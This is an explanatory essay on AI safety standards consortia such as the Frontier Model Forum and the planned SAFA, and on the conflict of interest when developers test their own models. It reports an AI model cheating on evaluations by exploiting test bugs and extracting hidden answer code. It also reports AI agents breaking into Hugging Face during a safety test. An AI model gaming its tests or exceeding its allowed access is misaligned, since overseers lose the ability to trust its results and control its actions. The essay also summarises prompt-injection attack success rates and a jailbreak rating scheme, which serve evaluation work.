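# Industry consortia for AI safety standards and the conflict of interest in developers measuring their own systems

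## What a pre-competitive safety consortium does, and what it means to define a measurement

Companies that compete for the same customers sometimes collaborate on pre-competitive research, which is work whose results serve every firm and do not determine who wins a sale. A consortium is an organisation through which several firms fund and steer such work. Its convener is the firm or firms that start it and so draft its first agenda, membership rules and budget. Chip makers, car makers and nuclear plant operators have all set up such bodies. In artificial intelligence, the joint work mostly concerns safety, such as ways of testing whether a model will help someone break into a computer network. News reports in September 2026 described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a common standards body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

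People disagree about who should control measurement in such a consortium. Some hold that a defensible shared framework would benefit every developer, while others expect the firms that convene it to set terms that suit themselves. Under a compromise, industry would pay for the measurement but not choose the tests or testers. The disagreement matters because whoever designs a safety measurement has a lot of discretion over it.

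### Research, standards and compliance

Crash testing gives an example of joint research among rivals. For side impacts, the US Department of Transportation used one dummy and the European crash standard another. Results differed around the world, according to The Auto Channel (2005), and car makers ended up running several development programmes for different markets. In November 1997 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), rather than a car maker, convened a project to build a single side-impact dummy, WorldSID. Page reports in *Performance of the Prototype WorldSID Dummy in Side Impact Crash Tests* that the US, Japanese and European car industries made large contributions through their trade associations, and that several governments and the European Commission added money or work. The project planned to release the full specifications to the public. The work was pre-competitive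 because a better dummy doesn't help any one manufacturer sell cars.

Building the dummy was research into a test method, which is a separate job from setting a standard. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, gives the international definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. ISO wrote a standard for the dummy itself, the first part of which is ISO (2022), and a European Union directive set out how to run a side-impact test on a car. A safety standard for AI would likewise state what a developer must test or do, how, and what result is acceptable. The definition doesn't specify whose consensus counts, which is an important gap when three companies propose to write rules for an industry.

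Someone then has to check whether a given product meets the standard. The Ford Falcon that the WorldSID team struck at 50 km/h already complied with the European directive, and the car's compliance was established separately from any work on the dummy. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts such checks by who performs them. A "first party" is generally the supplier, a "second party" the buyer, and a "third party" an independent body with no interest in the transaction. Governments also carry out checks. A manufacturer may test its own product and declare that it complies, but it may not certify the product, because StandardsPortal defines certification as the work of a third party. An audit is a check of a company's systems, records or practices against stated requirements, and its value depends a good deal on which party carries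 it out.

In AI, one company often does all these jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new family of models, applies the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and concluded that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote the framework, reported on the testing and announced the conclusions. In NIST's terms, that is a first-party declaration, even where outsiders contributed some of the tests. A consortium could take over one of these jobs without the others, just as a group can fund a crash dummy without helping to decide which cars pass.

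### The choices inside a measurement

Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare systems. A threshold is the score or finding at which a system passes, fails or needs extra safeguards. Turning the question "is it safe?" into a published score takes at least six decisions.

Whoever defines a safety measurement must choose which harm to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance, such as biased answers or known tricks for getting past a refusal. Another 33 searched for new forms of a risk people already understood, and two looked for behaviour nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 stated explicitly which risks they covered, so a reader could easily take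 a good score on one of the other 138 as broader assurance than the test supports.

Tasks then have to stand in for the harm, since a tester usually cannot produce the real thing. How well a task measures what it is meant to measure is called "construct validity", and the record here is poor. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative. BBQ, a widely reported bias test, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and rankings on BBQ accuracy followed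 rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues do not attribute all of the disagreement to bad construction, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But that still leaves a benchmark's designer free to choose which of those things to measure.

Choosing tasks also means choosing which ones to drop. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic explained that it had retired one benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads during a task. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing them. The replacement came from a partnership that included the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government testing institutes and other developers. The reason is good, and an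 evaluator with no stake in the results might have done the same, but it was the developer who decided to stop reporting the old benchmark.

How hard the tester tries can matter more than anything so far. Suppose a system fails on 1% of attempts and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 1% for a single attempt, about 10% for ten and about 63% for a hundred. A tester who tries once will almost certainly report a clean result. A tester who tries a hundred times will more likely than not report a failure. It is the same system, and both reports are accurate.

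Real attempts are not independent, which changes the arithmetic, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a success. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking switched on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 67% of the scenarios, or 27 of them. It succeeded in 13, because the successes were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak. When Anthropic added software that inspects incoming material for injected instructions, the attacker succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios. An honest headline could therefore give a failure rate of 0.18% or 32.5%, depending on whether the safeguard was on and whether the writer counted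 attempts or scenarios. The success rate climbed more steeply for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

A scoring rule has to cover results that are neither clear successes nor clear failures. A clear example comes from METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that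 detailed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| METR's treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

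METR did not call any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that at 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Each way of treating the cheating can be defended, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task but has shown that it can get around the rules, which may be the more worrying skill. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

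A threshold determines whether a score passes or fails. In the Opus 5 experiment, the model would comfortably pass a limit of 1% of attempts. If the limit were one scenario in ten, it would fail without the extra safeguard and only just pass with it. Safety engineers in older industries express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure and weigh it against the severity of the consequences. Yu and colleagues found little of this in AI. Of their 210 benchmarks, 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and 14 of the 36 that distinguished degrees of harm gave a principled reason for the grading. They also show why a plain refusal rate makes a poor threshold. Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, so it would clear a 95% threshold on both. But once Yu and colleagues accounted for how often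 users make each kind of request, the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate.

The last decision is what to publish. Readers cannot work out the hundred-attempt figure from the one-attempt figure alone, because it depends on how the failures cluster. When VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection disclosures of four developers in June 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rates grew with repeated attempts. Academic practice is not much better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The company being tested may also have a say in what is published. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood the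 review as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions because of it. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Where the conflict of interest lies

A party has a conflict of interest when it makes these choices, or can overrule whoever makes them, and gains from one outcome of the measurement. The conflict comes from the party's position and implies nothing about its honesty, so a developer with scrupulous staff still has one. Carelessness alone does not create one.

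A team that hopes for a pass can bias the result without falsifying anything, because most of the choices have more than one defensible answer. If each of the six choices had only two, there would be 64 versions of the same test. The team may find the arguments for some versions a little more persuasive, or look harder for errors in a bad result than in a good one. Setting the rules beforehand limits this. METR's standard method settled in advance how to score cheating, though METR then declined to trust the number it produced.

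Which result benefits a developer can depend on how the result will be used. A company selling a coding model benefits from a long time horizon, but the same company benefits from a short one if it must hold back a model that crosses a threshold for AI self-improvement. Anyone reading a developer's test results therefore has to ask what the developer stood to gain or lose from them. Whether developers' results tend to favour their interests is an empirical question, and a conflict of interest alone doesn't show that they do.

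When a consortium makes these choices instead of one developer, its members share the conflict of interest. Each member has reason to object to a test that favors a rival, but no member has the same reason to object to a threshold they can all pass, or to a testing budget too small to find the failures they share.

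## The AI industry's shared safety bodies and the one now planned

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, already share one consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a copy of the joint announcement, the founders wanted to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks, and to build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. So from the start, the member companies meant to work on the tests that others would use to judge them.

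### The Frontier Model Forum

The members both pay for the Forum and govern it. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that the Forum is funded by fees from member firms and is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations. Representatives of those firms sit on the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2023. Reuters (2023) reported at the time that the Forum would set up an advisory board in the coming months to help guide its strategy. The Forum's current account of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board.

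To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for dangerous capabilities. For example, if the best model in wide use a year ago scored 60 on a benchmark and today's best scores 90, a model that scores 65 would still count. The Forum deliberately chose a loose definition so that more firms with something to contribute could take part. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum said it had required both to demonstrate a record of building safeguards into development. It had the same six members when Meserole (2026) testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

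The remaining conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* concern how a company behaves. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations, and that it has review processes that could lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support. A company could meet all these conditions without its model passing any particular test, because the criteria require a review process but let the company decide the outcome.

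The Forum's most practical work so far may be the exchange of information among its members. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to share what they learn about threats to frontier models and weaknesses in them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or to operate on its own. The firms' lawyers helped to define what the agreement covers. Sharing is voluntary, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so a member that finds an embarrassing flaw in its own model has no duty to tell the others.

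The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders can verify little of this because the firms exchange the material privately, but it is plausible. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and no firm loses a customer by warning a rival about it, so this kind of sharing is nearly a textbook case of pre-competitive work.

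The Forum also funds research and publishes guidance. Its safety fund began in October 2023 with commitments of more than $10 million from the Forum's backers and partners, and in June 2025 the Forum announced grants for work on biological risks from AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) divides the Forum's work into biology, cybersecurity, the science of AI safety, information-sharing and "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers set their own thresholds, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the Forum began publishing a series of technical reports on those frameworks, starting with guidance on how to assess a model's dangerous capabilities. The reports offer methods for developers to apply to their own models. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, grades named models with its AILuminate safety benchmark, but the Forum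 does not grade named models.

The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, but it does comment on draft government guidance. It lists four such comments between September 2024 and September 2025. Three went to NIST or to the AI Safety Institute, then an office within NIST. The latest concerned NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI systems. The Forum's comments have no more legal weight than anyone else's, but few other commenters can draw on technical staff at six large developers.

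The Forum's draft for rating jailbreaks goes further towards a measurement standard. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 as a preliminary method for comparing the risk from jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* likens it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for flaws in ordinary software. A rater gives each jailbreak between zero and three on four scales:

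- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it opens up
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

The first two scores describe severity and the others likelihood, and the combined rating runs from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can move the result. A capability gain score of three means the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as the same model without safeguards. A zero means the attacker gains nothing over existing models and tools.

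The baseline therefore changes over time, depending partly on what the members themselves release. If a jailbreak gets one developer's model to write attack code that no other available tool can produce, it scores high on capability gain. If a rival then releases a model that writes the same code without a jailbreak, the score falls, although nothing about the first model or its safeguards has changed. This is reasonable, since an attacker would no longer need the first model, but it also means that one poorly safeguarded product can lower the severity rating of everyone else's failures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

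### A government convener and a neutral host

The US government set up a much larger consortium, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through NIST in February 2024. More than 200 organisations joined at the launch, including all six of the Forum's current members as well as universities, non-profit groups and companies that use AI without developing it. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities with its partners but cannot pay them, so members pay for their own participation.

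NIST does not sell AI models. The consortium's first agenda came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and covered adversarial testing, capability evaluation, risk management and the labelling of synthetic content. A developer in this consortium is one of hundreds of members, while in the Forum it has a representative on the governing board. Like the Forum, the consortium cannot make a company submit a model for testing or hold back a release, because membership is voluntary and its guidance is not binding.

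A government convener has a different weakness, because its priorities change with elections. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had it put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI still tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, so anyone planning a private testing body in the United States has to decide how that body will relate to CAISI.

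Companies can also have an outside host administer a shared body. OpenAI did something like this in 2026 when it backed the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit trade association that provides a legal and administrative home for projects, mostly in open-source software, that rival companies develop together. In many of its projects, companies that pay for the highest level of membership get seats on a governing board that controls the budget, while a separate committee of contributors makes the technical decisions. In a safety body, the technical committee would matter more than the choice of host because it would decide the tasks, scoring rules and thresholds.

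### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something more ambitious than any of these in an essay on X on 14 July 2026. He argued that artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away and that the world was not ready for it. He wanted a US-led standards body to examine the most capable models before their release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision.

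Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need to attract first-rate technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The US government would back the body, and most of its board members would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the review would later become mandatory. Start-ups would get exemptions.

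The proposal therefore separates payment from control more clearly than the Forum does, where the companies that pay the fees also fill the board. The value of that separation would depend on who appoints the independent members. Testers who have a model for only 30 days can make a limited number of attempts to break it, so they may miss a rare failure. A fixed end date for a mandatory review may also put pressure on them to report whatever they have found by then. But developers can hardly plan a product around a review with no end date, and a voluntary scheme without a deadline would probably attract few models.

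### How the federal plan became an industry plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea during the summer. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

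The companies had first wanted the government involved. The fullest public summary of what happened next is a Chinese-language article by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the same report, attributes the failure to a lack of support for the draft order inside the Trump administration. Both explanations may well be true, since public opposition from two prominent executives would have made the order harder to defend within the government.

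The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government would step in any further. The three companies convened the new body partly because of that instruction, and after failing to get a public one. They did not simply appoint themselves as rule-makers, though they are still the ones drafting the agenda.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with SAFA on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed that the three-company effort exists. The name, timetable and design come from The Information's unnamed sources, and the other outlets that described the plan in September mostly repeated that article. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, said it had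 not independently verified the report.

### What SAFA would do, and whom it would cover

According to 李, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would specify what developers must do to honour their existing voluntary safety commitments. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors, and 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that these would apply to auditors of both models and the laboratories that build them.

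Each of these functions would fill a gap. Developers have made many promises in general terms, such as to test a model "thoroughly" before release, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept such a promise until someone defines what it means. Qualifying auditors may be the most powerful function. A body that decides who counts as a competent auditor can influence audit results without testing any models itself, by admitting firms that test in one way and excluding those that test in another.

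The working group had not settled whether SAFA should run safety and capability tests itself. CAISI already does some of this, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up as testing frontier models became more complicated. Some wanted to add to CAISI's tests. Nobody had decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, or whether they would overlap. If both tested the same model and reached different conclusions, the developer would have a reason to cite the more favourable one, unless the two bodies had agreed in advance whose result would count.

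The reports also did not say how SAFA would enforce anything, and Stan observes that its powers remained undefined, although it was to follow the model of FINRA, which can fine and expel brokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without government oversight, SAFA would have to rely on contracts with its members, on publicity, or on customers and insurers who insisted on its approval.

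Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reached a certain level of capability. SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so its choice of threshold would decide who has to comply as well as who passes. The rules for membership were still open. Meta met the Forum's definition of a frontier developer when it joined in 2024 and is still a member, so the two bodies would apparently use different cutoffs.

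A company like Meta that starts outside the planned body avoids the early cost of the tests, but it may later have to meet standards its competitors wrote. Critics, including the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, have objected to the three companies' role for related reasons.

The working group was also discussing names. For chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, 李 lists:

| Person | Background |
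|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser on AI policy under Trump until June 2026, earlier a partner at the investment firm a16z |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of the White House science office under Biden |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former US secretary of state |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR; a candidate for scientific adviser |
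| Paul Christiano | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation and adviser to CAISI; a candidate for scientific adviser |

The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, and some may have dropped out of consideration since. 金融界 reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. The political names suggest that the body is meant to be acceptable to both parties in Washington. The scientific names show how few people have the experience to judge tests of frontier models and no connection with any of the interested parties. Barnes runs an organisation that evaluates the convening companies' models. Christiano sits on the board of a foundation tied to one of those companies and advises the government office whose work SAFA might duplicate.

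None of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch by 4 December 2026. The plan allowed for early 2027, but SAFA was still a proposal with no published charter, budget or list of members. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes Hassabis as the chair of Google DeepMind, who gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and intends to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended their launch. The principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. They are not intended to shape a future system of regulation, so they leave open the questions about tests and auditors that SAFA would have to answer.

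### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report on SAFA, six companies signed a separate agreement with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the plan also includes oversight by company boards and that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

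The signatories overlap only partly with the membership of the other bodies.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum member | SAFA working group | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |

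Only the three companies behind SAFA belong to all of them. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the joint regulator, were willing to sign the accord. One likely reason is that the accord lets each company manage its own controls and choose its own auditor, with no shared body to set a threshold that a rival might have drafted.

On 3 December, the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to deadlines. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, attended in its place. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed to set up in-house teams and appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to oversee the safety of their models. By the same date, they would announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to stop models getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards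 for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each company would "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors therefore arrive up to a month before the standards. In January 2027, an auditor may have little to check a company's practice against beyond the company's own announcement. CNA also does not say whether the six companies will adopt one common minimum or each write their own. If each writes its own, two companies could both pass their audits while meeting quite different requirements.

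SAFA could in principle supply both a common standard and a list of qualified auditors. But even if it opens on the schedule that The Information reported, the companies will probably have hired their first auditors before SAFA has any rules for qualifying them.

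## The case that a defensible shared framework benefits every firm

Supporters of a common AI safety standard claim it would benefit every developer, including those that had no part in writing it. Several supporters run companies that would have to comply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute. He hopes the leading laboratories can establish common safety standards (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Hassabis replied that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" and linked to his own proposal for a standards body (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early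 2027*, 2026).

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out this reasoning before any of these statements were made, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. Suppose that being first to release a new kind of model is worth a lot. A company that trims its safety work will release sooner, so its rivals trim theirs to keep up. They finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products. Each company would have preferred that everyone stay careful, but a company that did so alone would have fallen behind.

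Askell and colleagues express this as a condition. A company will be careful if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to be careful or careless, and p is one company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. A careful company receives a if its rival is also careful and b if it isn't. A careless company receives c if its rival is careful and d if it isn't. With the invented values a = 3, b = −2, c = 4 and d = 0, a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful (3 each) than if both were careless (0 each). Now suppose a common test exposes careless developers, and the loss of customers lowers c from 4 to 2. Being careful is then the better choice if p is above 2/3, and the rival's published test results may give the company reason to think it is.

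The model assumes that being first is an advantage, but Askell and colleagues concede that in other markets late entrants often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which have plenty to gain from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize drug companies for safety failures. They thought AI developers faced less of that pressure, which would leave developers to create some of it themselves.

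### Sharing the cost of test methods

Suppose a suite of tests for some danger costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five developers. No developer will build it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 4, even though the suite is worth 20 to the group. If all five split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists related savings. Developers that exchange evaluation methods avoid repeating each other's work, and pooled computing power lets smaller laboratories run tests they couldn't run alone. Testing one another's models can also reveal dangers that a laboratory's own staff tend to miss. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted this kind of testing in 2025.

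In this example, though, a developer does even better if the others pay. If the finished suite is public, a developer that contributes nothing still gets the full benefit of 4. Three developers could fund the suite at about 3.3 each and still come out slightly ahead, so two of the five can avoid paying. If a third drops out, the remaining two would owe 5 each, more than the 4 each would gain, and the project would fail. A consortium can discourage this with a binding commitment, such as the three years of funding that the Frontier Model Forum requires of its members. It could also restrict the suite to members, but then outsiders couldn't use it to check anyone's results.

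### Reputation, comparison and the law

An accident at one developer can hurt the others, because customers and legislators who can't tell developers' practices apart may well punish them all, for instance with a law that binds the whole industry. During a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. 李 reports that the incident made the three-company plan for a standards body more urgent. A shared standard gives each developer some influence over its rivals' worst conduct. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which they submit to inspections by their own industry organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

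This should matter less to a company with a better reputation than its rivals. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said of Anthropic's planned share offering that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". A company with that credibility might not want to share it with its rivals. Amodei has said that Anthropic set out to make AI companies compete on safety, which seems at odds with treating safety work as pre-competitive. But developers can do both if they share the test and compete on the results, as car makers can with a common crash dummy.

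Customers need something like a common test before they can reward the safer product. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which people rely on but can't directly evaluate. If customers can't tell which AI system is riskier, they won't pay more for the safer one, and its developer has less reason to spend money on safety. Governments have the same problem when developers use different methods. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that two developers with different scoring rules could report very different results for equally capable models.

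In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Some thought certification would encourage companies to adopt a standard because they could show the certificate to customers. However, developers change their models so often that a certificate might soon lose its value. In some industries a few dominant buyers can insist on certification, but AI's customers are spread across so many sectors that they have less power to do so.

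The interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping standards and guidance documents, which is a reason to want a single framework, though each new body that promises one adds to the overlap. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the "Paris call", in which ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, so two of the three companies behind SAFA have promised common standards in a second forum without the third.

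Following a recognised standard can also give a company legal protection. In the European Union, standards written for the AI Act will create a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators will assume that a company following them has met the corresponding legal requirements unless evidence shows otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but Roberts and Ziosi expect many companies to use them for this reason.

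A private consortium can't create that presumption by declaring its own tests adequate. The standards have to come from CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations the EU asked to write them, so a consortium would need to get its work into their standards. It might do this through ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, whose standards are the basis for many of the European ones. Outside organisations can submit their own technical specifications to ISO and the IEC for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this faster procedure involves less rigorous scrutiny and so risks capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it covers instead of the public. Where no statute gives a standard special status, a company can still cite it in court as evidence of reasonable care, but a judge may decide that the whole industry was careless.

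### Expertise and access inside the laboratories

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies also hold the unreleased models, the training records and the logs of attempted misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards "and how they test them". A standard written without the developers might require the wrong tests.

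Official standards bodies also work slowly. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, long enough for a developer to release several new models. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want these bodies to focus on well-established practices and leave detailed test methods to organisations that can move faster, including industry consortia with highly skilled technical staff.

But they credit government AI safety institutes with the same skill and speed. Industry insiders doubt CAISI's technical expertise and budget, according to ETV Bharat. They may be right, but they would gain influence if others agreed, and a bigger budget for CAISI would address the complaint just as well as a private body would.

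A company can also grant outsiders access. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges, company laptops and ongoing access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. So the concentration of expertise is a good reason to have developers' staff help write the tests, but a weaker reason to give developers the final say.

### What makes a framework defensible

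Most of these benefits depend on outsiders trusting the framework. Developers could still save money on tests they use internally, but a customer, judge or minister who thinks the developers rigged a test won't credit them for passing it.

A framework is defensible if its authors can justify it to someone who doesn't trust them. They have to publish their reasons, such as why they made 200 attempts to break a model and why they set the limit at 1% instead of 5%. Without those reasons, a critic has little basis for disputing the numbers.

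Outsiders also have to be able to reproduce the results, which requires the tasks, the scoring rule and the same version of the model with the same settings. But if developers train on published tasks, later scores mean little, and a detailed test for help with biological weapons could itself be useful to someone who wants to make one. Askell and colleagues accept that developers can't safely share everything. An outside organisation could instead hold the sensitive material in confidence and repeat the test itself.

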